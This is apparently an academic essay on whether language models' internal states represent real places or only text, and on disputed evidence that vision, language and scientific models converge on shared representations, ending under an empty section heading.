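Level 3 requires the system to use the state. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an experiment that meets this requirement. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probes associated with a city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little.

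Even a state's use may not determine its content. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and makes the frog snap at them. According to Baker and colleagues, people still debate whether this state is about "frog food" or "small moving objects". The debate about latitude is similar, because it asks whether a state is about a place or about the word for it.

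Philosophers can argue that language models have representations without answering this question. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient:

- The state carries information about some feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

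The latitude direction would probably meet all four, but Yetman explicitly takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the models do represent the world. In their survey of theories, they find evidence that the models' internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of things and result from a kind of selection. They still consider it an open question what exactly in the world these states represent.

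### Content from function

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content comes from its function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske hold that a state similarly represents whatever it has the function of indicating or of helping the organism respond to. A state can therefore be wrong, roughly as a heart can fail to pump.

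People who accept this can still disagree about the frog. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander thinks the corresponding state in toads is about small, dark, moving objects. Williams reports that Nicholas Shea describes the frog's task as catching flies, or something nutritious. In Shea's view, frogs kept snapping at dark specks because the specks were usually food, so a frog that catches an inedible speck has failed.

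Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model is similar enough to natural selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce errors. Training doesn't change weights at random, as mutation changes genes, but they think this is irrelevant, since both processes establish a distinction between working normally and malfunctioning.

On this view, the function of the latitude direction depends on why training kept it. The immediate reason is that it helped the model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text, just as a grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Real latitudes affect what people write about climate, borders and travel, so they probably help explain why the direction was useful. But latitudes affect training only through text, so defenders of the theory need a reason to trace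 the explanation back to the places themselves rather than only to the words.

The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate acts just like the original, but it has no evolutionary history, so classical teleosemantics implies that none of its states is about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

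A neural network could be a Swampman too. Suppose a computer picks weights at random and, by luck, picks exactly those of a trained model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both networks, but according to classical teleosemantics, only the trained one would have a state about latitude. If that theory is right, no experiment on a finished network can establish what its states are about unless researchers also know how it got its weights.

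Shea's theory is more flexible. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. For Shea, functions can come from evolution, from contributing to the system's own survival, or from learning through feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour in the past.

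Williams uses this theory to argue that a model's tasks depend on how developers trained it. Training first compares each prediction with the actual next token, so it doesn't penalise a false continuation that people are likely to write. Developers then train many models on human ratings, in which false answers get lower scores because they are false.

To illustrate the difference, he imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

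On this account, the reading for Ostby is more likely to count as a mistake if the model has gone through the second stage. But human raters would look Ostby up in an atlas and reward the wrong answer. Williams could reply that raters usually know or can find out where places are, so they mostly approve answers because the answers are true. Ostby would then be an exception, and the model would share the raters' mistake. This reply seems plausible for latitudes, but less so for subjects on which the raters are often wrong.

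Yetman objects to tying representation to success at all. If someone always holds a map of Toronto upside down, she will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. A defender of Shea could reply that the map represents Toronto because of its history of successful use, and that this person's misuse depends on that history.

### Structure is cheap

Other theories start from the fact that a map resembles the area it represents. Two sets of things have a *structural correspondence* if someone can pair their members so that relations within one set match relations within the other. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to have strong connections with each other, so the pattern of connections corresponds to the layout of the places. The latitude direction has a structural correspondence too. Its readings for Nairobi, Rome and Oslo might be −1, 42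 and 60, which matches the cities' order from south to north.

This looks promising for language models, because a model's states can have the same pattern as a set of cities without the model seeing a city. But a shared structure is easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if Russell were right, we would know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

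To see why, take a teacup, a comet and a waltz. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can define one that consists of

(teacup, comet), (comet, waltz), (teacup, waltz).

We can define a relation that orders a teacup, a comet and a waltz in the same way as "is south of" orders Nairobi, Rome and Oslo. The readings −1, 42 and 60 then correspond to the teacup, the comet and the waltz as well as they correspond to the cities. We can do the same with any three objects, and with larger structures if there are enough objects. We could insist that only natural relations count, such as being farther south, but then we are relying on more than structure. Putnam's argument about the rock depends on the same freedom to choose a mapping.

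Williams accepts that structural correspondences are easy to find and says that only those a system exploits can give its states content. He divides exploitation into two requirements, one of which is *causal sensitivity*, meaning that the system's processing must depend on the internal relations that make up the correspondence. For example, slight differences in colour between a person's neurons might happen to match some pattern in her surroundings, but nothing in her brain responds to those colours, so they don't represent the pattern.

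Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) as evidence that language models can meet this requirement. They found that when a model gives the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular vector, and without it the model would output "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was processing "China" tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism.

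The other requirement is *success relevance*, meaning that the system's success must depend on how well the two structures match. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match wouldn't help the frog catch flies. This requirement rules out the teacup and the comet.

Finding a map in a model's activations doesn't rule out that they represent word statistics rather than the world, since word statistics contain a rough map too. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match first one structure more closely, then the other. The model exploits whichever structure helps it more when the match is improved.

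For latitude, researchers could push a model's activations towards each city's true latitude and then towards the latitude that Barenholtz's static word vectors predict. Chen, Gan and colleagues tried only the true coordinates. Williams also thinks they were wrong to score the models on correct answers. Neither model had received human feedback, and he would score such models on how well they predict text.

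This test could show whether an internal state is about the place or about the words that tend to appear near its name. It is less able to show whether the state is about the place or about what people write about it, because representing Ostby's true latitude doesn't help a model predict text if every text contains the error. But people seldom write down latitudes. They are more likely to mention how late the sun set, which a model could predict better if it represented the true latitude.

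At midsummer, daylight lasts about 16 hours at 50° north and almost 19 hours at 60°. Suppose people in Ostby accurately record their 16-hour days in diaries. Changing the reading from 60 to 50 might then improve the model's predictions of the diaries and worsen its predictions of the atlases. If so, the later layers would be using the state as a latitude and getting the right day length from it, and it would be hard to argue that the state is only about atlas entries. Someone could still add "according to the diaries" to every description of the state, as Quine would expect, but this becomes more awkward with each new kind of text.

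### Interpreting the whole system

Interpretationists ask which beliefs and desires make the best sense of a system as a whole, rather than starting with individual states. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the project to Davidson, who in 1973 asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis instead imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Daniel Dennett's related idea, the *intentional stance*, is to predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent.

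An interpretationist would decide what the latitude direction represents by looking at how the model uses the information in many situations. Suppose it gives sensible answers about Oslo's daylight, its climate and the shortest route from there to Rome. If the best explanation is that the model takes Oslo to lie at 60° north, then that is what it represents, and the content is about the place. The reading for Ostby is then a false belief about Ostby, or something close to one. Similarly, we would say that someone who learns about Ostby from an atlas has a false belief about the town, even though everything she knows about it comes from text.

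Interpretationists also judge the accidental copy of a trained model differently. If interpretation depends only on what a system is like and how it behaves, the copy represents Oslo's latitude as soon as it exists.

Chalmers wants to apply Lewis's project to AI. He calls this *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. These attitudes include beliefs and desires, but he also counts simpler states like those of a thermostat, which represents one temperature and aims at another. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that records the most important of these attitudes as they occur.

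The latitude direction would supply only part of an entry in such a log. A reading of 60 doesn't specify the city, or whether the model believes the city is at that latitude or is only supposing it. If a model is processing a novel in which Oslo is in the tropics, it may need to represent both the real latitude and the fictional one.

Chalmers also describes results that bear on whether an internal state is about a word or the place it names. Researchers altered one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. But when they began a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". He notes that such changes seem sensitive to the particular word used, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately. If the latitude direction were equally tied to particular names, that would count against the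 view that it is about the place.

Chalmers says that most theories of mental content rely on information, use or both, and that neither is widely thought to be enough on its own. He calls it "tricky" whether language models' attitudes are about words or the world, but thinks the models can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world.

The content of an internal state may also depend on the environment. Hilary Putnam argued that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth but would refer to something else on a planet where a different substance looked the same and filled the oceans. An interpreter who knows only a network's internal states might therefore be unable to tell what they refer to. Chalmers suggests using descriptions that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here". For Oslo, the equivalent might be "the city that these texts call Oslo".

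Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers rely too much on internal evidence. Several groups have looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe trained to detect truth might instead detect whether experts widely believe a statement, because the two labels agree on most statements. A probe trained on coordinates from an atlas has the same weakness.

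They also doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To find out which a system has, a researcher needs to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the system responds.

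Friedman and Duede describe research on weakly electric fish as a model for this kind of work. Scientists had been testing the fish with electrical signals that covered the whole body. When they observed the fish hunting, they realised that prey produces much more localised signals. They then tested the fish with localised signals and found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

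Friedman and Duede are right that a probe alone can't rule out these alternatives. But they don't reject internal methods, which can be combined with behavioural tests. For example, a researcher could change the latitude direction while the model answers a quiz, plans a route and continues a novel. Behaviour can show whether the state is about the place or about what people write only if the two possibilities would lead to different behaviour in some of the situations tested, as with the diaries from Ostby.

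### A model of text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on the philosophy of science to ask what a language model represents for its users, as one might ask of a city map or a model of a pendulum. A map might represent Lisbon because it resembles Lisbon, because its users intend it to, or because there are norms for its proper use. Ruyant prefers the account based on norms because he sees problems with the other two. Resemblance does not easily explain how an inaccurate map can still be a map of Lisbon. Intention would make misuse impossible, because a person who tried to find her way around Brussels with the map would turn it into a map of Brussels.

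He concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, where its makers decide what is appropriate through their choice of training data and human feedback. A conversation with a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, in which the model helps the user imagine how such a conversation would go. Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that the models represent the world directly:

- Many tokens are fragments of words. One model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these fragments don't stand for anything in the world.
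- Developers train the models on text, and anyone who wanted a model of the world would have used data about the world.
- The makers themselves call them language models.

Ruyant calls these reasons debatable, and they are weak objections to the claim that the latitude direction is about a place. Researchers usually look for such a direction at the last token of a name, where the model can already have combined the name's fragments. He also grants that a representation of the world could emerge from text if representation depended on similarity. If norms determine what a model represents, it matters that companies offer chatbots as assistants that answer questions, and that many people use them that way. Ruyant considers this a misuse that companies encourage. But on his own theory, makers and established practice set the norms, so it is unclear why this practice shouldn't count.

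His conclusion about whole models doesn't settle what their parts represent. A model whose purpose is to produce appropriate text could still contain a state that represents latitude, because information about where a city is can help the model produce appropriate text about it.

### What an intervention could resolve

| Theory | Decisive evidence | Verdict on the latitude direction |
|---|---|---|
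| Information alone | What the state correlates with | About the place, the word and the text at once |
| Teleosemantics | Why selection or training kept the state | Disputed, since the explanation can stop at the text or continue to the place |
| Shea's account | Which outcomes feedback stabilised, and how the state contributed | More likely to be about the place if feedback rewarded true answers |
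| Structural correspondence | Which correspondence the model's success depends on | Open until researchers compare the map with word statistics |
| Interpretationism | Which attitudes best explain behaviour across situations | About the place, if the model uses latitude consistently |
| Ruyant's norms | What makers and established practice treat as proper use | The whole model represents appropriate text, with no verdict on single states |

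Interventions could help decide whether an internal state is about the place or the word. Researchers could change what a model has stored about the latitude of St Petersburg and see whether its answers about Leningrad change too. If they don't, the state is probably tied to the name. Researchers could also run Williams's comparison between true latitudes and word statistics, and look for real places like Ostby, where published facts are wrong but other texts reflect the truth. Any of these results could change the mind of someone who accepts that content depends on use.

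Other disagreements would remain. Interventions can't determine whether a state is about latitude or distance from the North Pole. They also can't determine whether a model's success consists in producing likely text or true answers, which affects the verdict on Ostby under Shea's account. Shea would answer that question by looking at the history of training, while an interpretationist would look at the model's present behaviour. Shea and an interpretationist could agree about every measurement on the accidental copy of a trained model and still disagree about whether it represents anything.

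## Measuring whether different models converge

The latitude direction belonged to a single language model. Researchers can also compare separately trained models to see whether they arrange the same cities, pictures or molecules in the same way. The comparison uses only how close the items are to each other within each model, so researchers don't have to decide what any of the models' states are about. Convergence is the further claim that these arrangements become more alike as models improve.

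The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Other researchers have since corrected the paper's experiment, enlarged it and argued about the corrections.

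### Pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, which turn images into activations. They grouped the models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks had more similar arrangements of activations for the same 1,000 photographs than models that solved fewer.

Their better-known comparison was between vision and language models. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to the vision models and only the captions to the language models. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The vision models had learned in several ways, such as labelling photographs or filling in missing patches.

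For each item, the researchers listed the ten nearest other items in the vision model and the ten nearest in the language model, and counted how many appeared on both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of the ten that appeared on both lists, averaged over all items. They could not know in advance which layers would match best, so they tried every pair and kept the highest score.

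Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, and the relation was roughly linear. More detailed captions also raised the score, as did training a vision model on images and captions together, as one would expect. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with large differences still to explain.

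### The score by hand

Suppose there are five captioned pictures, and each model's activation for an item is a single number instead of hundreds or thousands. The vision model puts the wolf next to the dog, which looks similar. The language model puts the cat next to the dog, perhaps because people write about both as pets.

| Item | Vision | Language | Two nearest, vision | Two nearest, language | Shared |
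|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 4 | dog, cat | tiger, cat | 1 |
| Cat | 4 | 1 | tiger, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Tiger | 6 | 6 | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 2 |
| Bus | 12 | 12 | tiger, cat | tiger, wolf | 1 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. If we count only the single nearest neighbour, the score drops to 0.2, because the models agree only on the bus's nearest neighbour. If we count the nearest four, every list contains all the other items and the score is 1 whatever the models have learned. A score therefore means little without k, the number of neighbours, and n, the number of items.

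Two unrelated models would share some neighbours by chance. Each of the k items on one model's list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other's, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). In the example, this is 2/4, or 0.5, which makes 0.7 less impressive. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 means that the models share an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

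### Looking alike by chance

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, not just each item's neighbours. The most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), computes how similar every item is to every other in each model, then measures how well the two sets of similarities match. Huh and colleagues tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They thought CKA was too strict, since the exact similarity between unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

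Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large models can also score as similar on such measures when they have nothing in common. One reason is their width, which is how many numbers an activation contains. Over a limited set of items, two columns of random numbers nearly always correlate a little. CKA adds up the squares of these small correlations for every pairing of a number from one model with a number from the other, and wide models have many more pairings. If all the numbers were independent and random, two models with a width of 100 would get a CKA of about 0.09 on 1,000 items, and two with a width of 200 would get about 0.17. In the experiment on images and captions, the ratio of width to items went as high as 8. The chance level of the neighbour score, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

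The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144, so reporting the best pair favours deeper models. This affects every measure, including the neighbour score.

To find out how much similarity chance produces, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image got a random one, and then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took as a threshold the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If the real score is s and the threshold is t, the corrected score is

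(s − t)/(1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. Perfect similarity remains 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and other global measures fell similarly. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to distances between close items showed no agreement after the correction, so the models seemed to match in which items were near each other but not in how near they were. In the example above, moving the bus from 12 to 1,000 in one model would change its distance from every other item without changing any list of neighbours.

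Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and they report little evidence for global convergence, which is a weaker claim than having evidence against it.

### Disputes about the correction

Local and global measures may differ partly because the neighbour score ignores distances and CKA uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a global measure that also ignores distances. It connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. In the example, the vision model's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to tiger and tiger to bus. The language model's tree links dog to cat,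 cat to wolf, wolf to tiger and tiger to bus. The trees share two of their four links, wolf to cat and tiger to bus.

On the same 204 pairs, the share of common links generally rose with model size even after the correction. But when shared links also had to have similar lengths, the score fell to between 35% and 39% of its original value under a moderate requirement, and to less than 6% under a stricter one. The rise with model size also flattened.

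The spanning tree may be less global than it seems. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the model pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links, so the new measure mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1.

Shi and colleagues also think the correction can remove too much. The chance level of a maximum over layers depends on the models and can rise with their size, so subtracting it can cancel a real trend. For the LLaMA models, the trend in CKA with model size was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. It would be strange for larger models to be so much less similar to vision models, which suggests that the correction removed more than chance similarity. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the corrected trend kept its sign.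 They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

The neighbour score survived the correction, but its meaning depends on which items are in the collection. In the five-item example, the bus's nearest neighbour was the tiger in both models, but only because the collection contained no better match. If we added pictures of a tram and a bus stop, the nearest neighbour might become the tram in the vision model, because it looks like a bus, and the bus stop in the language model, because its caption contains the word "bus". Both would be better matches than the tiger, but the models would no longer agree.

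Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this on a large scale. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as the starting points but searched for neighbours in larger and larger collections. For one vision model (DINOv2) and one language model (OpenLLaMA), they found:

| Neighbours counted | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
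| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| One hundredth of the collection | About the same as for 10 | Stable |

The drop remained in collections of up to a million items when Koepke and colleagues reselected the best layers for each collection size, and when they replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words, so neither badly chosen layers nor short captions explain it. Other vision and language models showed the same pattern, as did smaller tests that compared text with video and text with sound.

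With k fixed at 10, models are less likely to agree on the nearest items in a larger collection, because those items are closer together and a small difference between the models is enough to change the list. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the drop at least partly to the change of scale. Koepke and colleagues agree that the score becomes more fine-grained, but when they compared two language models with each other, or two vision models, the scores in the larger collections stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Since a larger collection doesn't necessarily bring the score near zero, the drop reflects something specific to comparing images with text.

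Another of their experiments shows a weakness in the score. Many pictures can fit one caption, and vice versa. When they added more images for each caption, up to twelve, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA hardly changed on the same data. The vision model's lists had filled up with other pictures for the same caption, which the score counted as disagreement, so the low score here is a poor measure of how similar the models are.

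### How local is "local"?

Koepke and colleagues object to the conclusion that models converge on local neighbourhoods. Ten items out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, and the same fraction of 15 million would be about 150,000 items, too many to call a small neighbourhood. They argue that the "local" agreement that survived the correction and the "global" agreement that didn't both reflect the same coarse overlap. Two models can do well on the original test by grouping animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles.

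This is a fair objection to the word "local". It doesn't undermine Gröger and colleagues' finding that the overlap is greater than chance, and rises with ability, on the 1,024 items they used. But the rise also seems to come from the coarse structure. With a million items and k = 10, better language models no longer had clearly higher scores, but the trend returned when k was set to a hundredth of the collection.

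To see what the models share, Koepke and colleagues compared them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They measured how similarly two models rank all the distances between items. Two vision models from different families scored about 0.82, and language models agreed with each other just as well. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the level for vision models. On CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions in which the items vary most, it was 83–92%. Longer captions improved agreement only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

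Vision models all arrange the items within a class in much the same way, and language models share a different arrangement, so noise alone doesn't explain why the two kinds of model differ on the finer details.

### Scores relative to chance

Someone could defend convergence by pointing out that the agreement expected by chance also falls as the collection grows. With 15 million items and k = 10, chance agreement is about 0.0000007, and the measured agreement of 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times that. (Koepke and colleagues give a figure of about 800, which would fit a collection of one million.) At 1,024 items, the ratio was only about 14, so by this measure agreement increases greatly as the collection grows.

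Koepke and colleagues think this ratio measures the wrong thing. Two identical models would share all their neighbours at every scale, whereas these models share fewer than one in a hundred. A large ratio shows only that the agreement isn't due to chance, and coarse agreement is enough to produce one. Suppose two models sort 15 million items into the same 12,000 groups of 1,250, but arrange the items within each group in unrelated ways. Each item's ten nearest neighbours come from its own group, so the expected overlap is 10/1,249, or about 0.008. That is about 12,000 times the chance level, even though the models agree only on which items belong to each group.

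Twelve thousand groups would still be a fairly detailed classification, so "coarse" is relative here. But when Koepke and colleagues looked at examples of matching nearest neighbours in the larger collections, they found that most were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. Some of the remaining 0.008 therefore probably doesn't reflect agreement about categories.

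### Has the trend continued?

The original study predicted that better language models would align more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, using the original 1,024 items and k = 10. They fitted a line to the 19 models from the original study and used it to predict the scores of newer ones.

Whether the line still holds depends on how one measures ability. On tests of science questions, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, it predicted the newer models' alignment scores worse than guessing their average would have. Models better than the best of the original set did not have higher alignment, and the scores seemed to have levelled off. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the line still had some predictive value, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49. When the researchers used CKA or the ranking of distances instead of the neighbour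 score, the old trend failed on all six tests.

The comparison used only versions of DINOv2 as vision models, and the largest of these predates many of the newer language models. A fixed vision model could limit how far any language model can align with it. The result therefore shows that improving language models alone no longer raises the score much, but not what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

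### Translating between models of text

Models that work with the same kind of data give stronger evidence of shared structure. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, or vector, which search engines can use to find similar passages. Vectors from one embedding model usually can't be used directly with those from another. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that translates between them, trained without any examples of the same passage embedded by both models.

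They collected vectors for a million passages from one model and for a million different passages from another. They then trained a second network to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and trained their translator to produce vectors that this network would classify as real. At the same time, the translator had to preserve how similar the passages were to each other, and translating a vector into the other model's space and back had to return roughly the original.

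To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether it was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others. When two models were built on the same earlier network, the untranslated vectors already passed this test almost every time. Pairs built on different networks are more informative because their untranslated vectors almost never passed, while the translated ones passed between 82% and 100% of the time. This would hardly be possible if the models shared only broad categories, because the translator had to find the right passage among thousands using only the shape of the two sets of vectors.

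The method has clear limits. The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia text, and on medical records the success rate for pairs built on different networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, which was also trained on images, it ranged from almost zero to 72%. In one test, cutting one model's share of the data from a million vectors to 50,000 lowered the success rate from 92% to 81%, and cutting it to 10,000 lowered the rate to 1%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Their results support the idea that English text models share structure on familiar kinds of text. They don't show that models share more structure as they improve, because the experiment didn't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

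### Models of matter

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trend in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. They compared 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive the positions of atoms in space, and others receive a molecule written as a string of letters and symbols. A few were ordinary language models.

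Models that read small molecules as strings and models that use their atomic positions agreed more than vision and language models had in the original study, on a measure related to the neighbour score. This is less surprising because the strings for these molecules contain most of the relevant information about their shape. Among models of materials, those that predicted a material's energy more accurately were more similar to the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues used only each model's last hidden layer, so a search for the best layers can't have inflated the scores. But many of the 59 models are versions of the same design or learned from the same data, so they aren't all independent cases.

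The study's most useful result for judging convergence comes from tests on unfamiliar data. On materials like those in their training data, the weaker models differed from one another, apparently because each had learned a different imperfect solution. On large, complex molecules unlike that data, nearly all the models did badly, yet their activations contained almost the same information because they had all lost the details that matter for such molecules. High similarity between models can therefore mean that they are missing the same information.

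On familiar materials, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same design, but on the unfamiliar molecules, design mattered more. Accurate models were not always alike. MACE-OFF, for example, predicted the energies of small molecules well but was not very similar to the other accurate models.

### What is established about convergence

Good evidence shows that vision and language models agree on broad groupings far more than chance would explain. But once the collection is large, they agree on very few of an item's closest neighbours, and nobody has shown that they are approaching the same arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" across different kinds of data as well as different designs, which is too strong for images and text.

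Models that process the same kind of data represent it much more similarly than models that process different kinds. An item has many of the same close neighbours in each model, even in collections of millions. Text models share enough detailed structure that one model's representations can be translated into another's without matched examples, at least on familiar text.

Whether models become more similar as they become more able is less settled. Similarity increased with ability among the language models in the original study, as measured by neighbours in a small collection, and among models of materials on familiar data. Among newer language models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge mostly no longer come with greater similarity to a fixed vision model. Researchers disagree about whether global similarity between vision and language models rises with size, because the answer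 depends on how they choose layers and correct for chance.

Shi and colleagues suggest keeping such claims apart by ordering the tests by strength. If two models agree on all distances, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. A claim that models converge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of agreement is increasing, for which items and at what scale. None of these measurements shows why the models agree. The agreement could come from a shared world, shared training data or a shared design.

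## Judging whether convergence supports realism

Huh and colleagues explain the agreement between models by pointing to the world. One underlying reality produces both pictures and sentences, they argue, so models that learn enough from either will recover the same thing. Someone could accept every similarity score and still reject this explanation. As an argument for realism, it has four steps:

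1. Separately trained models organise the same inputs in increasingly similar ways.
2. The best explanation is that they are approaching a common target.
3. The target is the structure of the world that produced their data.
4. So the world has a structure independent of the models, and capable models are recovering it.

The measurements bear directly only on step 1. Huh and colleagues claim a convergence much stronger than the overlap between neighbours that they measured, as Shi and colleagues point out. Steps 2 and 3 are bridge principles, which would need a defence even if nobody doubted step 1.

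### Convergent realism and Laudan's objection

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. In *What Is "Realism"?*, Putnam (1975) gave the usual argument for realism, that if there were no electrons, it would be a miracle that theories about electrons predict so much correctly. He also thought it significant that new theories tend to preserve old ones. A new theory only has to match the observations its predecessor got right, and keeping the old laws as well is often the hardest way to do that, yet physicists usually manage it. For example, Newton's laws are still approximately right in Einstein's theory when speeds are low and gravity is weak. Putnam's explanation, which he took from the philosopher Richard Boyd, is that trying to keep the old laws works because they were approximately true and their terms referred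 to real things.

Agreement between neural networks could be better evidence in one respect than agreement between old and new theories in physics. Physicists know the old theory and try to preserve it, while separately trained networks have no access to each other. But physicists can test a theory on parts of nature that nobody has looked at, and most networks learn only from data that people have already collected.

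The best-known objection to convergent realism is historical. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing. One is the theory that light travels through an aether, a substance filling all of space. The physicist Augustin Fresnel's version implied that a disc's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle. Nobody expected this, but experiments confirmed it.

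Laudan's historical examples, which he used to argue against inferring truth from success, also count against inferring truth from agreement. Lavoisier, Laplace, Black and Cavendish all used caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. Research on neural networks has found similar cases. A transformer predicted simulated orbits almost perfectly without having learned Newton's force law, and models of matter had very similar activations for unfamiliar molecules that nearly all of the models predicted incorrectly.

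Putnam had anticipated the objection that if scientists kept discovering that the previous generation's unobservable entities don't exist, we would have to expect the same of ours. He replied that an old term can still refer to something the old theory got partly wrong. Nothing exactly fits Niels Bohr's early description of the electron, but particles with the right charge and mass exist, so we can reasonably say that Bohr was talking about them. This reply is hard to apply to a network, because an activation has no author whose mistakes we could charitably correct.

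A different reply suits networks better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Philip Kitcher and others say we should believe only the parts of a theory that were essential to its successful predictions. Researchers can intervene on the parts of a network to find out which are essential, but historians cannot do this with the aether.

The encyclopedia also describes a more general objection, that such arguments ignore base rates. Suppose that 1,000 features could appear in trained models, of which 50 reflect the structure of the world and 950 come from the way people collected the data. If 90% of the features that reflect the world recur across models, but only 20% of the rest do, then 45 + 190 = 235 features recur, and only 45 of them (19%) reflect the world. Recurrence raises the probability that a feature reflects the world from 5% to 19%,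 but whether it makes realism likely depends on the starting figure, which nobody knows.

### Learning how often things occur together

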